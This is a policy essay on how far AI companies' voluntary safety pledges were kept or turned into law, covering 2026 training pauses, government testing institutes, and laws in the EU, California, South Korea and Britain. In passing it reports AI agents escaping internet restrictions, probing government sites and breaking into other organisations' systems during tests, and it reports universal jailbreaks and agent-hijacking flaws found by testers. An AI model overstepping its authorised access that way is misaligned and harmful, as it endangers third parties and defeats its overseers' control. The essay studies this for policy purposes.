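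Anthropic hasn't withdrawn from the Seoul commitments, so it is still publicly committed to the original halt promise even though its own policy no longer contains it. Critics can fairly say that rewriting the policy has made a future breach more likely, but Anthropic won't have broken the promise in practice if it never builds a model whose risks exceed its thresholds.

Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. A company that gave no reasons for weakening a commitment broke the pledge under either interpretation. Readers also have many revisions to track. METR lists four versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to May 2025, and five more since February 2026.

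### The pauses of 2026

Both companies paused some of their work after loosening their promises to stop. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

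Eleven days later it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

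In September, after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models. It promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

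The best evidence for crediting the Seoul promise with these costly decisions is the August pause of work on Astra. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, regardless of release plans, and OpenAI restricted development when it thought Astra might have reached that level. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold, and two days later it began the release, limiting the most powerful cyber functions to a small group of testers. Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, but the sequence is recognisably the one the Seoul text describes.

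However, OpenAI had a framework before the Seoul pledge, so the pledge deserves at most part of the credit. The framework also explains the withheld release of GPT-6.1 less well. METR lists biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as the areas where the framework sets thresholds. A model's tendency to exceed its instructions isn't one of them. But the framework does require safeguards against misaligned models once a model is capable enough in one of those areas, so OpenAI could have withheld the release on that basis.

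The incidents of that summer explain the timing of the pauses much better. OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. The pauses followed within weeks. Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, so its decision to stop didn't depend on that promise.

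Fear of liability is hard to separate from the incidents, since the incidents created the liability. A company whose agents have already broken into somebody's computers will find a second break-in much harder to excuse in court. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation added to the legal risk, which both companies could see regardless of the Seoul commitments. But both also published accounts of what their models had done, which plaintiffs could use against them. That suggests they weren't thinking only about lawsuits, although early candour can also reduce the penalty.

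Companies showed some restraint before the summer. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that companies judged some models of early 2026 too consequential to release without robust restrictions. Anthropic later released a successor, Fable 5, with safeguards, but within days the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to order its suspension. That order did not depend on Anthropic's view of its own thresholds.

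Keeping the halt promise would be harder than pausing was in August and September. A company would have to stop before anyone had been hurt, because its own tests predicted serious harm, and stay stopped while competitors carried on. In the summer of 2026 the harm had already happened, and the two leading developers were in trouble at the same time, so each lost less by slowing down. OpenAI also decided for itself when to end its August pause, which lasted two weeks.

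## What governments learned while the rules were voluntary

British ministers said in 2023 and 2024 that they had to understand AI before they could write sensible laws for it. This justified waiting only if officials learned what they needed to know to write a law at least as fast as they would have by requiring companies to tell them.

Governments mainly needed to find out what the models can do, which safeguards and tests work, and how to run a public body that can judge both.

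| What a government needs to know | Good evidence that it learned this | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What models can do | Results on the same tests over several generations of models, including unreleased ones | The number of models tested |
| Which safeguards and tests work | A flaw that testers found, the developer fixed and the testers then rechecked | A developer's statement that the testing was useful |
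| How to run a competent testing body | Skilled staff, stable leadership and findings that change decisions | A launch event or a large budget |

### How the testers got access

According to Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, Sunak announced in June 2023 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to new models. At Bletchley that November, he described a wider agreement for companies and governments to test new models together before release.

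In the UK government's published statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), the companies only "recognised the importance" of collaborating with governments on tests. None of them promised to hand over a particular model. The statement doesn't specify how long before release testers would get a model, whether they could test it without its safeguards, or what would happen if they found something dangerous.

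The statement also refers to governments' role in testing models "developed within their countries". Nearly all the leading companies were American, so this wording left Washington with the main responsibility for testing, even though Britain had just set up the first testing institute. The statement still allowed countries where companies only deploy their models to take steps to protect their own citizens.

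In April 2024 Politico reported that three of four leading developers had not given the British institute access to their models before release. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the report, the three were OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, while Google DeepMind had given access. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without leaving the institute time to test it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg of Meta told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

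Clark described the practical problem of giving testers secure access to a model that may keep changing until shortly before launch. Both sides can get better at arranging this. Clegg objected to Britain doing the testing at all, which the British institute could not resolve through technical work.

The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, thirteen months after the White House pledge. It later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Getting agreements with these five major developers had taken almost three years, and Amazon and Meta, which had both joined the White House pledge on its first day, were not among them.

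The agreements were useful once signed. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers also frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. If a public model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, a tester who has only that version can't easily tell whether the model would be able to explain it without safeguards.

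### Washington's control over access in 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models for dangerous cyber capabilities. Testing is still voluntary, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to create licences or permits for AI models. Under the order, national security agencies build a classified benchmark and decide which models count as "covered". They then ask participating developers for up to 30 days' access before the first release to trusted partners.

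The 30-day testing period is an improvement on Bletchley, which had none. But the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody outside the agency able to catch its mistakes. The White House finalised a framework for the tests in August. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

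That month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain's AISI until American officials had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official confirmed the request. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to certain American organisations. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

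On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* reports that this took weeks of talks with the American government and the companies. When reporters asked about access, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He was right to be cautious, since Britain had needed negotiations to keep access that it had announced as settled three years earlier.

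### What the tests found

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the best evidence that governments learned what models can do. It draws on two years of tests in areas such as cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and autonomous behaviour. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and 50% on average by the time of the report. Performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

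That rate gives some support to the British case for waiting. If a law takes two years to draft and bring into force, a capability that doubles every eight months will be eight times greater by then, so a rule based on one test score could be out of date when it takes effect. But the same rate is a reason to start drafting early, because officials who wait for the science to settle will fall further behind.

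In its public evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI used a more realistic test than separate hacking puzzles. The model had to take over a simulated company network that AISI had built, a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and getting through 22 steps on average. GPT-5.5, tested soon afterwards, completed it in two of ten.

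Ten attempts are too few to tell which of the two models is better. The network also had no defenders watching for intruders, and AISI cautioned that it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended one. But the results were precise enough for a legislator, since they showed that two companies had models that could sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network without human help. Officials knew this from their own tests as well as the companies' announcements.

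For a long time, governments kept most of what they learned private. The AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, but until then it had mainly shared the results with officials and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. A member of Parliament who wanted to propose a law in 2024 therefore had few of these results to work with.

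### Finding flaws and fixing them

AISI also tested safeguards. In every system it tested, it found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. Some jailbreaks took much more work to find than others. For two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Companies can evidently make misuse much harder. However, AISI didn't name the models, so their customers couldn't tell which had the better protection.

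In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), ministers claim that AISI helps companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used. A few cases give this some support. Before GPT-5.5 was released, AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests in six hours. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response, but AISI could not confirm that the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI then supplied had a configuration problem.

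This is good evidence that testing can find serious flaws in time, but weaker evidence that they get fixed. AISI could not require another test before the launch. OpenAI may have fixed the problem completely, but officials had to take its word for it, which government testing was supposed to make unnecessary.

CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken control of the computer it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day, which shows that cooperation can be fast. But CAISI had seen the product early and found these flaws in the released version, so the case does not show that testing before release is enough.

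In October 2026, American agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing. The practices draw partly on CAISI's experience of testing models securely, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### Building a competent testing body

Britain did this better than the United States. It recruited specialists early, including people from AI companies, and the government says AISI has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body. AISI's findings also reach the prime minister. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham had AISI publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks. He warned that AI development might soon involve few or no humans, and put AI safety at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, according to 10 Downing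 Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

Besides relying on his own testers, Prime Minister Burnham had telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to ask what they were seeing in their research. Three years after Bletchley, he had perhaps the best testing body in the world, but he still had to ask company executives how fast they were progressing, and he could not compel them to answer.

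The American institute has the advantage of being in the same country as most frontier developers, but it gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 the White House forced out a new director within days of his arrival, and his replacement left after a few months. The institute, renamed again and now abbreviated CAISSI, still had no permanent leader in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

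The institute has also stopped publishing its assessments. Administration officials told it to stop in June while they carried out Trump's order, and to take down its announcement of the May agreements, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times. OpenAI, which the government was testing, meanwhile lobbied to give the institute more resources.

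### What officials could not see

**Weight security.** Asking a model questions reveals little about how well its developer protects its weights, the file that contains the model. A tester could spend a month trying to get a model to plan a cyberattack and never find out that hundreds of employees can copy its weights. The testing agreements mainly cover the models themselves, and Wang and colleagues found little about weight security in companies' public documents.

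Governments have limited knowledge of models that companies use only internally. CAISI has tested some unreleased models, but a test shortly before release comes too late to catch what a model does during training or months of internal use. The Hugging Face attack happened during OpenAI's own testing. California has since sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Some of those incidents may already have been public, but if the allegation is even roughly right, tests of finished models gave officials a very incomplete picture.

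OpenAI responded to the pressure by letting four private evaluators study things such as its training data, source code, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. NIST's announcement describes no access this extensive for government testers. But OpenAI chose these evaluators and can limit what they see.

Officials also can't see what developers withhold, and developers are unlikely to choose what to withhold at random. Suppose a government tests nine of the ten leading models and finds that none can attack a power grid. This is reassuring unless the tenth company withheld its model because it was the most capable, in which case the government would underestimate the danger even though all nine results were accurate.

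### Would a legal duty have taught more?

In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued that under the voluntary system companies could decide which models AISI saw and how closely it could examine them, and that AISI could not stop a release if it found something dangerous. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted testing to be part of a regulatory system with legal powers to demand access and block unsafe products.

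De Zoete wrote in a letter to Parliament that AISI's "trusted relationships" allowed it to test models that represented jumps in capability across the industry. AISI has described itself from the start as a testing body and not a regulator, which may have encouraged companies to cooperate.

The most valuable learning arguably depended on voluntary cooperation. A company that wants help from testers may give them a version of its model without safeguards, explain how its filters work and let its engineers talk to them. It will be less forthcoming if the same testers can fine it or stop the launch, and if the law requires it to disclose something, it will ask its lawyers for the least it can hand over. A law written in 2023 might also have required detailed answers about biological weapons but left out agents that break into other companies' systems.

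Aviation gives this argument some support. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, in return for limited protection from penalties. The system collects reports of near misses that pilots might otherwise hide. But there is also a legal duty to report accidents, and the voluntary reports are still widely considered useful alongside it.

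The case for a binding law is strongest if the law only requires disclosure. Ministers feared that an early law would lock in the wrong safety standard, but a disclosure law doesn't need to set one. It could require developers to report which dangerous capabilities they tested for, what they found, how they protect model weights, and when their models escape control. Developers could choose their own tests. Officials would learn if those tests were poor, and would know much more about what to require in a later law.

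The United States briefly required developers of the largest new models to report their safety test results and how they protected the models' weights. Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed this duty under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order came three months after the White House pledge, which suggests that officials didn't need years of voluntary testing to know what to ask. Trump repealed the order within hours of taking office in January 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). The companies' reports stayed confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with the results of the voluntary tests.

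A British law would have been harder to use. Parliament could have required disclosure from any company selling a frontier model in Britain, but a company might have launched there late or not at all. A British law also wouldn't have settled the dispute of September 2026, because a company might have had to choose between breaking it and defying Washington, which had already used export controls against Anthropic that year. Compulsory disclosure to the American government might not have helped the public either, because the administration silenced its own testers.

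Still, governments could have had both a disclosure duty and voluntary testing. AISI could have run the same simulated attacks on Mythos Preview even if the law had required Anthropic to report its security measures and serious incidents. Some companies might have become more guarded, but OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements with the American institute while Biden's reporting duty was in force. A duty would probably have added little to what AISI learned about hacking ability, because that work required skilled testers and close cooperation. But governments would probably have learned much more, and sooner, about the security of model weights, internal use and incidents. Britain now seems to accept part of this argument, since Narayan announced in October that it would amend a cyber security bill to cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity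 Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

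## Which promises became law, where and when

By December 2026, binding rules somewhere in the world covered four of the five main promises that AI companies made in 2023 and 2024. Most of these rules came from the European Union and California, which had not negotiated the pledges. Of the three governments that negotiated them, only South Korea's had passed a law on the same matters. The United States had repealed its reporting duties after about a year, and Britain was still debating an amendment to a cyber security bill.

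The table shows the first binding rule that required companies to do what they had promised. It leaves out rules that only made them report whether they had done it.

| Promise | Pledge | First binding rule | In force | Months since the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul, May 2024 | California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 19 |
| Test before release | White House, July 2023 | EU AI Act | 2 August 2025 | 24 |
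| Report incidents | White House, July 2023 (loosely) | EU AI Act | 2 August 2025 | 24 |
| Secure model weights | White House, July 2023 | EU AI Act | 2 August 2025 | 24 |
| Halt if risks exceed the thresholds | Seoul, May 2024 | None | – | 30 and counting |

On 21 July 2023, seven companies promised to test their new models before release. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models, including by deliberately attacking them. This duty began to apply on 2 August 2025, just over two years after the promise. The European Commission could not fine developers for violating it until 2 August 2026, and models already on the European market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The companies made their promise in Washington, but more than 40 months later no US federal law required them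 to keep it.

The entry for incidents is the loosest match. Companies promised to "work toward" sharing information on risks, including attempts to get around their safeguards, but they never explicitly promised to report incidents to a government. Legislators created a much firmer duty than anything in the pledge.

The promises did not necessarily lead to the laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament voted to add duties for the models behind chatbots in June 2023, a month before the White House pledges. China has required security assessments of public chatbots since August 2023, but those mainly concern political content and have little to do with the pledges.

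### A year of compulsory reports in the United States

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the quickest attempt to put legal force behind the White House promises. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training or planned to train, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and how the models had performed in red-team tests. The department had 90 days to start collecting this information, so the duty took effect about six months after the pledge.

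The order required less of companies than they had promised, because it only made them disclose what they did. A developer with poor security had to describe it but didn't have to improve it. Developers also had to report the results of any red-team tests, but the order didn't require them to run any. Even so, officials could now compare a company's public statements about its security with what it was legally required to tell the government.

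In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the regulation when Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Trump could abolish the reporting duty without Congress because Biden had created it by executive order.

Congress has not replaced it. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as legislating without a comprehensive federal law.

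The bill closest to the pledges is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The bill would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan has since been rewriting it so that stricter state laws would remain in force. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

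The bill would make several of the 2023 promises binding nationwide. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Trump can still veto their bills. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

The administration has meanwhile kept asking companies to cooperate. It obtained another voluntary accord from six technology companies in September 2026. In October a new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, called on developers to immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Biden's order did not cover incidents either, so no federal rule has ever required developers to report them.

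### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The framework must explain how the company secures its unreleased model weights. New York's RAISE Act covers much the same promises and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

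The Seoul pledge left each company to write its own safety framework, and California's law makes those frameworks enforceable. If a developer's framework says it will stop training a model past a certain threshold, the state's attorney general can sue the developer for continuing. The law doesn't require a developer to include such a clause, and a developer that has one can remove it if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

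This gives companies a reason to promise less. Before 2026, a developer that broke a strict halting rule in its framework faced some embarrassment, but now it may also face a penalty. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The press reported competition as the reason, and that is probably enough to explain the decision. But if a law makes voluntary frameworks binding without setting a minimum, some companies are likely to weaken theirs first.

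### What Europe took from company frameworks

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The Commission's code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Its chapter on safety and security closely resembles the frameworks that companies had been writing since 2023. A developer has to define levels of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and say which safeguards it will add at each level. It should also estimate when its models will reach the next level. It has to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and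 harmful manipulation. Company frameworks already commonly covered these weapons and cyberattacks, but far fewer covered manipulation in a comparable way.

The code is firmer than the frameworks in several ways. A company has to give the Commission's AI Office its framework and, before putting a model on the market, a report on that model. It has between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. Before it proceeds, it also has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable by the criteria in its framework, a step the White House commitments left out.

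The Seoul companies promised to publish their frameworks, but the EU code calls only for summaries, and only where needed to deal with systemic risks. A British or American reader may therefore learn more about a developer from what it files in California than from what it sends to the EU.

Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. But companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that they do. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that didn't sign the White House commitments faced no comparable duties or fines under them.

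The pledges probably shaped part of the code. Officials and outside experts drafted it between autumn 2024 and summer 2025, when Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others were publishing frameworks to meet the Seoul deadline. The drafters could see which kinds of threshold companies had managed to define and what they had left vague. The duty itself would have existed anyway, because the European Union had adopted the AI Act by the time the companies signed in Seoul.

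### South Korea's law

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after it co-hosted the Seoul summit, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. They must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

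This is close to paragraph I of the Seoul text, without the phrase "as appropriate". The act leaves out most of the rest of the pledge. It doesn't require a company to publish a framework, define its own thresholds, or stop when it reaches one.

Enforcement is also light. The highest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is too small to matter to any company able to train such a model. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year on fines, so the first could not come before January 2027. South Korea shows that a government can obtain a voluntary pledge and legislate soon afterwards, but a developer deciding how much to spend on safety would probably still pay more attention to California or EU law.

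### Canada's code and the bill that lapsed

Canada announced a voluntary code for advanced generative AI on 27 September 2023, two months after the White House pledge. The code was explicitly an interim measure. Companies agreed to follow it ahead of binding rules under the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that had been before Parliament since June 2022.

The bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ends all unfinished business. By then the code had been in place for 15 months. Evan Solomon, who became AI minister that May, said the government would not bring the bill back in full.

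Canada had done much of what a careful drafter would recommend. The code named the law that would replace it, and the bill was already in Parliament when companies signed. But the bill failed and the code stayed in place. Nothing in the code required the government to try again, so it became a substitute for the law even though nobody had chosen that.

### The British bill that has not come

Britain has promised a law on frontier AI more clearly than the United States has. In its June 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the new government used the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, to say that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation for these developers. The list of bills published with the speech included no such bill.

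In November 2024 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a Financial Times conference that a bill the following year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. This was the clearest statement by any minister that a pledge would become law. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had postponed the bill by at least a year because they wanted a broader one that also covered copyright. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill.

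After the incidents of that summer, ministers began talking about legislation again. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his plans included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

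The nearest thing to a promise becoming law is the amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that ministers tabled on 19 October. It would help the government find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

People disagree about how much the amendment would do. Smith (2026) warned in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Jack Miller of the company HelmGuard thought it addressed only a small part of the problem. According to Miller in *Cyber security*, the clause would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but would leave the reporting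 of near misses voluntary. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what it would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

Both views can be right, because a wide power to demand information need not put any standing duty on developers. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test environment and breaks into a British hospital's computers. Under the bill, the hospital would have to report a serious attack within 24 hours. Ministers could then demand information about the agent. But the developer would not have to report the escape, even if it noticed first, unless secondary legislation requires it.

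In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko proposed amendments to the bill on statutory powers for AISI, and another peer proposed a single regulator for cyber resilience, which the government rejected, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The bill was still not law on 1 December, when ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* described it as "upcoming". 10 Downing Street had just announced that the prime minister was asking AI companies to be transparent and offering them independent evaluation by AISI, which is roughly what Rishi Sunak had offered in 2023.

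### Britain's own conditions for a law

In February 2024 the previous, Conservative government had said it would consider binding measures if existing mitigations were no longer adequate and it had identified a targeted remedy. It would also have to doubt that all relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and conclude that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. Finally, it would have to be confident that a law could reduce risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition. These conditions didn't bind Labour, which had promised a law without conditions, but they are still a fair test because Conservative ministers wrote them to explain why they were not yet legislating.

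It is debatable when Britain met the condition that existing mitigations be inadequate. In early 2025 a minister could still have argued that safeguards were keeping pace with fairly limited models. The universal jailbreaks that AISI reported in December 2025 were good evidence that safeguards were inadequate. This was clear by the summer of 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems.

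The same document had already outlined a targeted remedy, a set of duties for the few developers of the most powerful systems. California, the European Union and South Korea have since passed laws that select developers mainly by computing power. A British drafter in 2026 could copy their rules on disclosure and incident reporting and correct what hadn't worked, but would find much less to copy on when a developer must stop.

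Doubt about compliance was justified two months after the document, when Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given AISI early access to their models. The condition refers to "all relevant parties", so a single important company that won't cooperate is enough to justify doubt. By February 2025 several signatories had also missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework. Some of those were far from the frontier and hardly relevant to British safety, unlike the three developers in Politico's report.

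The government had more or less conceded the lack of legal powers when it set the condition. It wrote that many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules on those who design and train the most powerful systems, and that these systems did not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that Britain still had no statutory power to gain access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a release. Existing law does let people sue over defective products and prosecutors charge hackers. But in October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on reform, opened a consultation on whether product liability should cover software and AI, however a company supplies them.

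Harm to innovation and competition is the hardest condition to judge, because nobody can measure a law's effect before it exists. It is mildly reassuring that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing frontier models in 2026 while California's law applied to them. A rule limited to companies that can afford such models would also spare start-ups. But Britain is a smaller market than California, so the risk of delayed launches is greater there.

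Neither side's numbers settle this. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the American government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, of which the group counted 131 enacted in 2025. The British committee argues that people won't adopt AI unless they trust it, and calculates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure doesn't measure how much of the gain a safety law would protect or cost.

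Britain met three of the five conditions for a law on disclosure, testing access and incidents by February 2025, and a fourth by the end of that year. The fifth depends on a forecast, for which ministers had some favourable evidence by 2026. A law that could stop a model also fails the second condition, because officials had not worked out when it should apply.

### Why the halt promise is the exception

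Several laws come close to the halt promise without making it binding. Under the European code, a company may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. This is nearly the same as paragraph IV of the Seoul text and has the same weakness, because the company sets the criteria. Under the code, however, the AI Office sees the company's reasoning and can challenge it. But the code is only one way of complying with the AI Act, and a company that hasn't signed it has no such commitment.

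Since August 2026, the AI Act has also let the Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is in some ways stronger than a company's promise to stop itself, because the company doesn't decide when it applies. But it takes effect later, on models already in the European market, while the Seoul promise was supposed to stop a dangerous model during development, before anyone could steal it or lose control of it.

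Other attempts never took effect. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits this ban. Canada's bill, which lapsed, would have let a minister order a company to stop using or offering a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The American suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 didn't enforce the promise either, because it relied on export controls rather than anyone's thresholds.

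Legislators can require a company to publish its risk thresholds without deciding how much risk is too much. They can't do the same with a duty to halt. If the law requires each company to stop at its own threshold, the company with the highest threshold has the most freedom, and the others have a reason to raise theirs. If the law sets one threshold for everyone, someone has to choose it and specify which test shows that a model has crossed it.

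The British committee wants a new regulator to be able to pause high-risk training and testing, prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks a company can't control, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. Leadership Now Project, a group of American business leaders, has similarly called for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, Lau and colleagues report.

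In February 2024 the UK government said that voluntary measures would help build technical understanding and a wider consensus on whether it would be right under any conditions to pause the development of a particular system. Nearly three years later, the first gap the committee listed was the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

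## Whether law would have come sooner, and what the wait cost

By December 2026 neither Congress nor the British Parliament had passed a law on frontier AI safety. Critics who blame the pledges for this deferral have to show that legislators could have written workable rules in 2023 and 2024, that the pledges reduced the pressure to pass them, and that the delay did harm. If a law passed in 2024 would have been useless, for example, companies did the public no harm by helping to stop it.

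### Whether workable rules were available

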